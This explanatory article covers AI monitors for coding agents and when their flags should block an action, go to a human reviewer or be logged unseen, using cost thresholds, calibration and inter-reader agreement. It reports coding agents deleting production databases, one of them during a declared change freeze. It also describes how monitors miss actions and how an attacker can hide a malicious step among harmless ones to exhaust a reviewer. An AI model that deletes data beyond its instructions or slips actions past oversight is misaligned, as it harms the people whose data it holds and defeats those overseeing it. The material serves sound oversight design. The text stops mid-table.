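# When an AI monitor's flag should override, inform or be ignored by a human

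## What a monitor's flag is and what can be done with it

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads the outputs or actions of another AI system and marks some of them as suspect. Each mark, with any score or reasons attached, is called a *flag*. Companies run monitors mainly on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands, editing files and calling other software. An agent that works for hours issues more commands than a person can check carefully, so the monitor reads them first. Somebody has to decide in advance whether a flag stops the action, goes to a person for a decision, or is only recorded in a log.

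Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "clean up the test data". The agent finds a table called `customers_copy` in the company's database, classes it as test data and proposes a command to delete it. Before the command runs, a monitor flags it because the request was vague and the deletion is permanent. The table may well be left over from testing, but it may also be a carelessly named table that holds the company's only current list of customers.

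The case is invented, but similar ones have happened. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all the backups. The production database is the live one that customers depend on, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent had run into a credential problem in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for trials, and then used an access token with very broad permissions.

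### The four parties and what each can see

The coding agent is the *monitored system*. It has the developer's request, the files it has opened and the results of its database searches.

The *monitor* has only what its designers pass to it, which can be much less than the full record. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The designers remove the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the monitor to a bad decision. They also remove the results of searches and file reads, since a web page or file can contain planted instructions. As a result, the monitor cannot tell where a name in a command came from. In the example, such a monitor would receive "clean up the test data" and a command deleting `customers_copy`, but not the search results that led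 the agent from one to the other. Even so, Anthropic found that the monitor did worse with the fuller record on a test set of overeager actions, where an agent goes beyond what the user asked for.

The *reviewer* is the person who sees a flag and decides what happens, in this case the developer. The developer can get information that neither machine has by opening the table, checking which programs read from it, or asking the colleague who created it. A developer who is in a hurry and skips these checks may have only one line of command text to go on.

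The fourth party is the organisation that set the rules. It decides which actions the monitor reads, what a flag does and who may make exceptions, usually without seeing the individual command. Some of its rules are stronger than others. In Claude Code, an organisation can forbid an action outright, and the software then refuses it before the monitor reads anything. It can instead write a softer block rule into the monitor's instructions, but Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that an exception added by a single developer can defeat such a rule. An agent may also break a rule it has been given. Fortune (2025) reported software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's account that his AI agent, made by Replit, wiped a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on all changes.

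### Blocking, advisory and suppressed flags

A *blocking flag* stops the action without waiting for a person, so the table in the example stays where it is. The agent can still continue its work. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path, and escalates to a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session. The agent in the example might then try a command that renames the table, or ask the developer which data counts as test data.

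An *advisory flag* goes to a reviewer, who decides whether the action goes ahead. The deletion waits at an approval prompt, where the developer sees it alongside the monitor's warning. An organisation that uses advisory flags also has to decide what happens if the developer doesn't respond.

The system logs a *suppressed flag* but shows it to no one, because it is too weak to be worth a person's attention. If the monitor gave the deletion a suspicion score of 0.2 out of 1, and the organisation displayed only scores above 0.5, the command would run and the score would stay in the log. Suppression saves attention but loses some correct warnings. Claude Code's monitor does something similar. A fast first pass flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and a slower second pass re-reads the flagged actions and clears most of them, so only 0.4 percent of harmless actions are blocked. In Anthropic's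 test on real overeager actions, the second pass also cleared some correct flags, which raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of responses: logging information, filtering or modifying content, flagging abnormal activity, shutting a system down and triggering failsafes. These fit into the same three treatments when sorted by who decides. A filter or shutdown that acts without waiting for a person is a blocking flag, and a log entry that nobody sees is a suppressed one.

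A flag *overrides* the monitored system when it stops an action by itself, which only a blocking flag does. A reviewer *overrules* a flag by setting it aside. Both can happen in one case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that the company built for its own long-running agents. Its flag overrides the agent by pausing the session, and the monitor alerts the user. The user examines what happened and can overrule the flag, letting the work continue, if the alarm was false.

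An organisation can also take away a user's power to overrule the monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, among the actions the company designed the monitor never to approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### Before the action and after it

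The monitor in the example reads the command before it runs, but other monitors review actions afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how AI companies watch the agents that do their internal work. Monitors go through transcripts of finished actions and flag suspicious ones, then human reviewers examine the flagged actions and choose a response.

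A flag raised after an action cannot block it. The flag can still be advisory or suppressed, but a reviewer who agrees with it can only limit the damage, by restoring `customers_copy` from a backup, withdrawing the agent's access or changing the rule. How much damage the reviewer can limit depends on the delay, and GovAI asks companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, so a monitor reading transcripts an hour later could have explained the loss but not prevented it.

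A monitor that reads a session afterwards can take longer, because no command is waiting. It can also consider the whole session, which helps it catch steps that each look acceptable but may add up to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI's pausing monitor falls between the two arrangements. It reads the session as it unfolds, and although it cannot undo a step already taken, it can stop later ones.

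Suppression is harder to notice in after-the-fact monitoring, because a transcript may pass through several filters before reaching a person. Companies test these systems with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag such transcripts but, as GovAI points out, not how many of the flagged ones pass the later filters and reach a reviewer. Without that figure, an outsider cannot judge how well the whole system works.

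### Four combinations of judgement

If the monitor flags the deletion and the developer also objects to it, the table survives. If the monitor flags it but the developer considers the table a leftover, the outcome depends on the type of flag. The developer can overrule an advisory flag, but a blocking flag stops the deletion unless someone with the power to set the flag aside does so. If the monitor stays silent but the developer happens to notice the name `customers_copy` on the screen, the developer stops the command.

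In the remaining combination, the monitor raises no flag, the developer has no objection and the command runs. This is nearly always the right result, since most commands are harmless. When the table is live, however, it produces the worst outcome of the four and leaves no flag, objection or disagreement for anyone to look into. People writing a policy on flags can easily forget this case because they naturally start from the cases that have one.

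An Anthropic experiment gives an idea of the numbers involved. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The monitor judged the same commands separately. Anthropic published the totals and the figures for the two cases in which the monitor and tester disagreed. The figures for the two cases in which they agreed follow by subtraction.

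| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor let through, so a dangerous command got past both in 110 sessions, about one in ten. The testers were not working on their own code and saw no flag, so the table does not show how a reviewer responds to a warning. It also contains no false alarms, because every command in it was dangerous. The figures should also be read with caution because Anthropic sells the product it was testing.

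The absence of a flag can mean that the monitor never checked an action, rather than that it checked the action and passed it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a security incident that internal OpenAI models caused involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors missed it because they did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in question. Such gaps can also be deliberate. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without calling the monitor, on the reasoning that people can review the edits later using version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. A developer who sees no flag therefore needs to know whether the monitor checked the action.

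### Measuring a monitor's errors

Four quantities describe how often a monitor is right. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are bad. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and *specificity* is the share of good cases that it does not flag. The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of flagged cases that are bad.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's monitor misses 17 percent of overeager actions and blocks 0.4 percent of harmless ones. The table below applies these rates to 100,000 actions, assuming for illustration that one in a thousand is bad.

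| | Really bad | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 83 | 400 | 483 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 99,500 | 99,517 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is 83 out of 100, or 83 percent. Specificity is 99,500 out of 99,900, or 99.6 percent. The PPV is 83 out of 483, or about 17 percent, so roughly five flags in six concern a harmless action. This happens because harmless actions are so common that the 0.4 percent of them that are flagged outnumber all the bad actions. If one action in a hundred were bad, the same monitor would have a PPV of about 68 percent.

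Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the general formula for medical tests, and it holds for monitors too:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In one example, three quarters of the patients given a liver scan had an abnormal liver, and 88 percent of the positive scans were correct. If only a quarter had had an abnormal liver, 45 percent of the positive scans would have been correct. A PPV measured in one company's traffic therefore does not carry over to another's. How low a PPV is tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

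### Why medicine and the courts are useful comparisons

Monitors for AI agents are only a few years old, but medicine and the law have been checking first judgements with second ones for much longer. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read the same X-ray and follow a set procedure when they disagree. Appellate courts have worked out over generations how wrong a first decision must be before they may change it.

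Medicine, though, often has a reference test that shows whether a prediction was right. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) works through a study of 2,162 men in which a blood measure, adjusted for prostate size, was used to predict prostate cancer. Biopsies showed that the measure had correctly flagged 489 men, wrongly flagged 1,400 and missed 10 who had cancer. No such test exists for the deletion of `customers_copy`, because whether it was wrong depends partly on what the developer meant to permit. Claude Code's monitor tends to fail at judging this. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but read something the user had said as consent. The lack of a reference test also makes the "really bad" column uncertain. Anthropic collected its 52 real overeager actions from sessions where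 an employee had refused the action or where it had been flagged afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed could not enter the set, so the monitor's true sensitivity may be lower than measured.

An appeals court makes its second judgement after the losing side complains and says where it thinks the error is. A monitor gets no such complaint, so it has to find the one bad command in a long run of harmless ones without being told where to look.

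## How error rates and costs decide what a flag should do

Whether a flag should stop an action depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Stopping a harmless command wastes time and can leave a job half done, while letting a harmful one run can destroy a company's data. An organisation that can estimate the likelihood and the harm, even roughly, can work out in advance which flags should block an action, which should go to a reviewer and which nobody needs to see.

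### The threshold for blocking

Let p be the probability that a flagged action is harmful. For a monitor that gives no scores and simply flags or does not flag, p is the PPV. Let C_block be the cost of stopping a harmless action and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking is a mistake only if the action was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Letting the action run is a mistake only if it was harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

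p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version of this rule for any system that sorts cases into two classes. The costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, provided both are in the same unit. Only their ratio matters, so doubling both does not change the threshold. It can therefore be right to block an action that is probably harmless, just as it can be right for a bank to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

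The threshold can also differ from one action to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15 percent, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4 percent. For the same reason, the threshold should be lower for a command that deletes a customer table than for one that deletes a temporary file.

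Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. C_miss is the difference in cost between letting a harmful action run and stopping it. If an organisation counts the lost data as a cost of missing the action and the saved data as a benefit of blocking it, it counts the same data twice and sets its threshold too low.

When people disagree about the costs, they can try several values. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to kidneys from deceased donors, where a model helps decide whether a kidney stays in the standard sequence of offers. Wrongly keeping it there costs 1 and wrongly taking it out costs β, so the threshold for keeping it is 1/(1 + β). The researchers chose seven values of β in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which lower the threshold from 91 to 10 percent.

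### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a *false positive rate* of 1 percent, meaning it flags 1 percent of harmless actions. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Its PPV is 18 out of 118, or about 15 percent.

If C_block is 1 and C_miss is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. The PPV is well above that, so the flag should block. Blocking all 118 flagged actions costs about 100, while letting them run would cost 18 × 50 = 900. The two harmful actions the monitor missed add another 100 in either case.

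Now suppose the agent is moving a company's records to a new system, and stopping a step means restarting the whole job. With C_block at 10 and C_miss still at 50, the threshold rises to 10/60, or about 17 percent, and the probability that a flag is correct is just below that. Although the monitor is as accurate as before, blocking would now cost 1,000, while letting the actions run would cost 900.

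An organisation can use the rule with only a rough estimate of how bad each kind of error is. With 18 true flags and 100 false ones, blocking does less harm overall whenever a missed harm is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a needless stop. A company may not know whether losing its customer table would be 50 or 500 times as bad as a needless stop, but blocking is the better policy in either case.

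A fixed minimum PPV implies a judgement about how bad a needless stop is compared with a missed harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can recognise unethical conduct before it happens. It classes a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25 percent of bad cases and has a PPV of at least 70 percent when 8 percent of cases are bad. That may be a reasonable way to compare models, but a 70 percent minimum for blocking would make sense only if a needless stop were more than twice as bad as a missed harm.

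### Adding a reviewer

Suppose the flag goes to a reviewer instead. The reviewer upholds a share h of the true flags and a share f of the false ones, and each review costs r. Compared with automatic blocking, review saves the cost of the harmless actions that the reviewer rightly releases. It adds the reviewer's time and the cost of the harmful actions that the reviewer wrongly releases. Per flag, review beats automatic blocking when

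(1 − h) × PPV × C_miss + r < (1 − f) × (1 − PPV) × C_block

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes an expected-value comparison of this kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The comparison requires the miss and false alarm rates of both, the costs and benefits of their decisions, and the probability of a failure. The condition above is a narrower case, because the reviewer sees only what the monitor has flagged and cannot catch anything the monitor missed.

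With the first pair of costs, 1 and 50, and with f and r both at 0.1, review beats blocking only if h exceeds about 91 percent. The reviewer rightly releases 90 of the 100 harmless actions, which saves 90. Reading all 118 flags costs about 12, which leaves a saving of about 78. Each harmful action released by mistake costs 50, so review still beats blocking if the reviewer releases one of the 18 harmful actions, but not if the reviewer releases two.

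The table gives the total cost of the 118 flagged actions under four policies, with f and r as before.

| Policy | C_block = 1, C_miss = 50 | C_block = 10, C_miss = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Let all of them run | 900 | 900 |
| Block all of them | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer with h = 95% | 67 | 157 |
| Reviewer with h = 80% | 202 | 292 |

In the first column, relying on a reviewer who upholds 80 percent of true flags has twice the cost of automatic blocking. In the second column, the same reviewer does far better than either automatic policy, and a reviewer who upheld only one true flag in eight would do about as well as letting everything run.

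Human review is therefore most valuable where a needless stop does a lot of harm. It is harder to justify where a needless stop does little harm and a miss is disastrous, even though people often want to send the most dangerous actions to a person. If C_miss were 500 instead of 50, h would have to exceed 99 percent. People may fall far short of that. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 14 percent of dangerous commands, though they saw no flag.

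### Delay, irreversible harm and what only the reviewer knows

The cost r includes both the time spent reading and the delay to work that depends on the flagged action. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for a missing piece of information or ask a busy person for it. Asking incurs a fee for the answer and a charge for each period of waiting. In one case, the agent's best policy after submitting its question is to keep searching until five searches have failed. An agent with a flagged command can likewise do other work while it waits, which keeps r down. In the example with costs 1 and 50, once r exceeds about 0.76, review costs more than automatic blocking even if the reviewer never releases a harmful action.

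C_miss is higher when the harm can't be undone. If the company can restore `customers_copy` from a backup in a few minutes, C_miss might be 5 instead of 50. That would raise the threshold to 17 percent, and the flag in the example would no longer justify a block. Taking a backup before each risky command can therefore prevent as many needless stops as a better monitor would.

When the stakes are high, the reviewer's accuracy also matters more than the reviewer's time. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior AI agent that can pass a task to a more reliable senior one. At the last step, the junior should escalate if its probability of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's reliability, γ is the cost of escalating and L is the loss from an error. If the senior is right 90 percent of the time and γ is a tenth of L, the junior should escalate when its own probability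 of being right is below 80 percent. As L grows, γ/L approaches zero, and the decision depends almost entirely on which agent is more likely to be right.

Minimising expected cost may be the wrong goal for the very worst harms. Expected cost is the same for a certain loss of 1 and a one in a thousand chance of losing 1,000. A company that could not survive the larger loss has good reason to block at a lower probability than the formula gives. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value.

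A reviewer who looks beyond the command text, for instance by opening the table, can be right far more often. Suppose such checks raise h to 99 percent, cut f to 2 percent and raise r from 0.1 to 0.5. With costs of 1 and 50, the 118 flags then cost about 70 in total, still less than the 100 for automatic blocking. Spending five times the effort per flag is worth it here because the reviewer gains new information.

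### When to suppress a flag

A flag is useless if it barely changes the estimated probability of harm. *StepShield* (2026) compares monitors for rogue agents on a test set in which 8.1 percent of cases are bad. One monitor, StaticGuard, matches actions against fixed patterns. It catches 86 percent of the bad cases but also flags 78 percent of the harmless ones, so its flag raises the estimated probability of harm only from 8.1 percent to 8.9 percent (its PPV), which will hardly ever change a decision. A monitor built on a language model catches 95.4 percent of the bad cases, flags 5.6 percent of the harmless ones and has a PPV of about 60 percent.

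A stronger flag may still not be worth a reviewer's time. Comparing review with the other two treatments gives two thresholds for p. Review beats letting the action run when

p > (r + f × C_block) / (h × C_miss + f × C_block)

and blocking beats review when

p > ((1 − f) × C_block − r) / ((1 − h) × C_miss + (1 − f) × C_block)

With costs of 1 and 50 and the reviewer who upholds 95 percent of true flags, these thresholds are about 0.4 percent and 24 percent. The organisation should suppress flags below the lower threshold, show those in between to the reviewer and block on those above the upper threshold. If the reviewer upholds only 80 percent of true flags, the upper threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the organisation should block on more flags. If the reviewer upholds as few as 14 percent, the band for review disappears, and the organisation does better with the simple blocking threshold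 of 2 percent.

These thresholds apply only if the reviewer has time to read every flag in the band. Otherwise, the lower threshold has to rise until the reviewer has time for those that remain.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer checking up to 125 agent actions, most of them hard cases. The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeds a set capacity. Each further review then lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57 percent of the dangerous ones, while sending 64 percent of actions let through 42 percent of the dangerous ones. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72 percent of actions and let through 22 percent of the dangerous ones, compared with 39 percent when every action was sent.

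An attacker could exploit a reviewer's limited attention by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. When the simulated policy escalated 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. With a policy that escalated 26 percent, it took about 100. Turan assumed the pattern of decline and did not measure it in people, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how real reviewers would perform. But the simulation shows that if attention runs out in roughly this way, showing a reviewer more flags can make an organisation less safe.

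### Graded flags

Sorting flags into bands requires a score, and the theory for setting cut-offs on a score comes from research on human detection. In *signal detection theory*, the scores a detector gives to harmless and harmful cases form two overlapping distributions. The further apart the distributions are, the better the detector. The designer chooses where to put the cut-off, and moving it to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa.

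Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, argued that when a person checks a monitor's alarms, designers should choose the cut-off that works best for the two together, rather than the usual choice of the one that makes the monitor perform best by itself. Working on cockpits, power plants and automated factories, they modelled the machine and the person as two detectors receiving noisy and partly correlated evidence. In their analysis, the best cut-off for the pair differed from the machine's best cut-off on its own, and depended on how the person responded to alarms and how much other work the person had.

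In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the *likelihood alarm*, which has several levels that indicate how likely a real problem is, such as a yellow light for "possible" and a red one for "probable". The monitor is no more accurate than it would be with a single alarm level, but it passes on more of what it has measured.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarm systems that divided their flags into one, two or three levels. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students had to do sums while deciding whether to repair containers that an alarm system had flagged. They could not inspect the containers. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty, and all the systems were equally accurate and flagged the same 68.

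| System | PPV of each level | Flags acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | 88%, 29% | 16 of 16, 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | 88%, 50%, 18% | 16 of 16, 12 of 18, 1 of 34 |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with two alarm levels than with one, and fewer still with three. They made fewer needless repairs, but the number of missed faults did not differ significantly. The payment scheme may help explain this. A needless repair and a missed fault each lost a student two points, so the cost threshold was 50 percent, and a student who followed it would have ignored the single-level alarm. The students followed the threshold more closely with the graded alarms. They acted on every red light, and they ignored about three quarters of the yellow lights when there were two levels and nearly all of them when there were three. The costs are very different for a monitor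 that guards against deleted databases, where a reviewer who skips most of the lower-level warnings could allow serious damage.

Three levels may also be more than people need. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had merged the levels into "act" and "ignore", in which case a single alarm with a stricter cut-off might work as well. Later work in the same laboratory supported this. Graded alarms also do not make up for a cut-off that is set too low. In experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that more false alarms made people worse at their other tasks, and that likelihood alerts did not correct this.

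### When the scores are wrong

All these thresholds treat the monitor's score as a probability. A score is *calibrated* if, of all the actions that score 0.2, about 20 percent are harmful. Monitors can sort cases well without being calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models, which classify messages to and from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable, and Qwen3Guard was more often wrong while more than 90 percent confident.

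If the score still puts the cases in the right order, the organisation can repair the threshold. Some classifiers rank cases mostly correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Elkan calls this type common and recommends finding by trial the score that corresponds to the desired probability. This fails when almost all the scores are at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a guard model that reasons before its verdict gave 99.8 percent of cases a score of practically zero or one. With false positives limited to 1 percent, it kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity. A guard trained to output only a label had an average calibration error of 4.3 percentage points, which a simple rescaling cut to 1.5. Even an error of 1.5 points can be too much near a threshold of 2 percent, because scoring a true risk of 3 percent as 1 percent reverses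 the decision.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether language models that are told the costs can decide for themselves when to involve a person. It covered eight models, none of them among today's leading ones. Each model made a prediction, for instance about a loan application, and then either acted on it or escalated to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate such predictions were. If a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75 percent. The models' actual switching points started at about 53 percent, and some were so high that the models escalated even near-certain predictions.

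Telling Qwen3.5-9B the cost ratio raised its share of correct choices only from 62 to 64 percent, though adding extended reasoning raised it to 79 percent. After training on worked cost calculations, the model chose correctly almost every time, but only when it was given the accuracy. Without that figure, it made one up and was correct about 84 percent of the time. The arithmetic is evidently easy to teach, so the main difficulty is getting a trustworthy probability. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, recommend judging classifiers by the quality of their probabilities across many thresholds and base rates. One such measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

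### When the base rate shifts

When a well-calibrated monitor moves to a setting where harm is rarer, a larger share of its flags can be false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect with a program that detects economic announcements from sudden jumps in stock-index futures prices. They used official records to check which of its finds were real. On the US central bank's meeting dates, when every candidate was real, none of its finds were false. On the first Fridays of each month, when 82 percent of candidates were real, 9 percent of its finds were false. On a wider set of dates, when only about 10 percent of candidates were real, 82 percent of its finds were false.

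Averaging the first two results would have given an expected PPV of 95.5 percent for the third set. The measured PPV was 18.3 percent, close to the 17.7 percent predicted by the standard formula. No one could have predicted the drop from the meeting dates, because they contained no false candidates to flag. A test set made up entirely of attacks has the same defect. It can be used to measure an AI monitor's sensitivity, but not how many harmless actions the monitor will flag.

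Elkan proved that scores can be corrected for a new base rate. The correction multiplies the score's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. If a monitor is calibrated on a test set in which half the actions are harmful, the old base-rate odds are 1 to 1, and a score of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. In the worked example, only 20 actions in 10,000 are harmful, so the new base-rate odds are about 1 to 499. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 499, a probability of about 1.8 percent, which is just below the 2 percent threshold for blocking.

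The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless actions have changed, and that each kind looks the same as before. It isn't enough if the new cases are harder to judge. *SCOPE* (2026) studies language models that judge which of two answers is better and decline to judge when unsure. When the researchers set a threshold on an easy benchmark to keep errors to 10 percent, then used it on a harder one, the error rate was as high as 20 percent. Going from hard to easy, the error rate stayed between 3.5 and 6.7 percent, so the threshold was stricter than necessary.

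Shifts of this sort happen in live use. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services without letting it affect patients' care. They had set its threshold using images mostly from around 2016. In late 2023 and early 2024, the system would have called back 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other for further tests, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. It could still tell cancers from normal images as well as before. The researchers attributed the shift to newer X-ray machines, changes in how human readers worked and a different mix of cases.

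The team raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. Nobody yet knew which women would turn out to have cancer, so the team had to go by the share of women the system flagged. An organisation running an AI monitor can track the same figure from the first day. A sudden rise means something has changed, but people still have to examine a sample of flagged and unflagged actions to find out whether the agent is behaving worse or the threshold no longer fits.

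## How far two readers agree, and how independent they are: evidence from pathology and language models

People who check a sample of a monitor's decisions will disagree with some of them, and sometimes with each other. When bad cases are rare, the percentage of cases on which two readers agree can be misleading, because they can agree almost all the time simply by both flagging very little.

### Cohen's kappa

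*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the readers agree. The chance agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if they assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

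*Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* (Gomes, Porto and colleagues, 2014) compared the original reports on 610 breast specimens with a later review by one specialist. The table shows whether the original report and the specialist each found atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth of cells in the milk ducts that is not cancer but raises the risk of it.

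| | Specialist: absent | Specialist: present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report: absent | 516 | 20 | 536 |
| Original report: present | 43 | 31 | 74 |
| Total | 559 | 51 | 610 |

The report matched the specialist's reading for 547 of 610 specimens, or 89.7 percent. By chance, both would be "absent" for 536/610 × 559/610 = 80.5 percent of specimens and "present" for 74/610 × 51/610 = 1.0 percent, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 81.5 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.897 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815), or about 0.44, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement.

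Most of the raw agreement comes from specimens in which neither side found the condition. At least one side found it in 94 specimens, but both found it in only 31. Doctors had sent all these specimens for a second opinion, so the specimens were probably harder than average to diagnose.

### High agreement on rare events

Kappa depends heavily on how common the bad cases are. Two monitors might each have the error rates from the earlier worked example, catching 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless ones. If both read the same 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and their mistakes are unrelated, the average results are as follows.

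| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 17 | 101 | 118 |
| A does not flag | 101 | 9,781 | 9,882 |
| Total | 118 | 9,882 | 10,000 |

The monitors agree on 98 percent of the actions, but kappa is only about 0.13. Two monitors that each flagged 118 actions at random would agree on 97.7 percent, which leaves little room to agree more often than chance. If half the actions were harmful, the same two monitors would agree on only 90 percent of actions, but kappa would be 0.80.

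A low kappa on rare events is therefore weak evidence that the readers are bad, and comparing kappas from settings with different base rates makes little sense. An organisation that reports kappa should also publish the two-by-two table, so others can see how often the readers agreed on the bad cases.

Neither figure measures accuracy. Two monitors that never flag anything agree on every action and classify 99.8 percent of actions correctly, but they miss all 20 harmful ones. Measuring accuracy requires a reference test, which pathologists and people who run AI monitors often don't have.

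### When the truth is an expert consensus

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope. For many borderline conditions, no further test can show which of two pathologists was right, so researchers use the joint opinion of experts as the reference.

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 pathologists in eight US states to each diagnose 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, using one slide per biopsy. This produced 6,900 diagnoses. A panel of three leading specialists had already diagnosed all 240 separately and settled their differences in meetings. The participants matched the panel's diagnosis 75.3 percent of the time, though the rate varied widely by condition.

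| Panel's diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Atypia here means the kind of abnormal growth described in the previous example. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the abnormal cells look like cancer but have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

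The 75.3 percent measures how often ordinary pathologists agree with experts, which is related to accuracy but isn't the same, so we can't simply conclude that the participants got atypia wrong half the time. Before their meetings, all three panel members had agreed on only 180 of the 240 biopsies. In the cases they eventually called atypia, their own first diagnoses matched that verdict only 80 percent of the time. Elmore and colleagues add that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict what happens to patients better than the participants' do.

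The result does not depend on a few unusual diagnoses by the panel. In 17 biopsies, the panel was divided at first and its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. Using the participants' diagnosis in those cases made little difference. But the test was harder than everyday work because it included far more borderline cases and the pathologists could not ask for more slides or further tests.

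The participants had some idea of when they were likely to disagree with the panel. They agreed with the panel in 82 percent of the cases where they did not want a second opinion, and in 63 percent of the cases where they wanted one.

### What a second pathologist changes

Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, tested how much second opinions help with pigmented skin lesions, which range from ordinary moles to melanoma. Each of 187 pathologists read 48 of 240 lesions without seeing the others' answers. The researchers then combined the answers by computer. If two readers disagreed, a third reader's diagnosis decided the majority, and if all three differed, the middle diagnosis counted. They did this for every possible trio of readers, about 11.6 million combinations, and compared the results with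 the consensus of three experts.

| Experts' diagnosis | Misclassified by one reader | Misclassified with second opinions |
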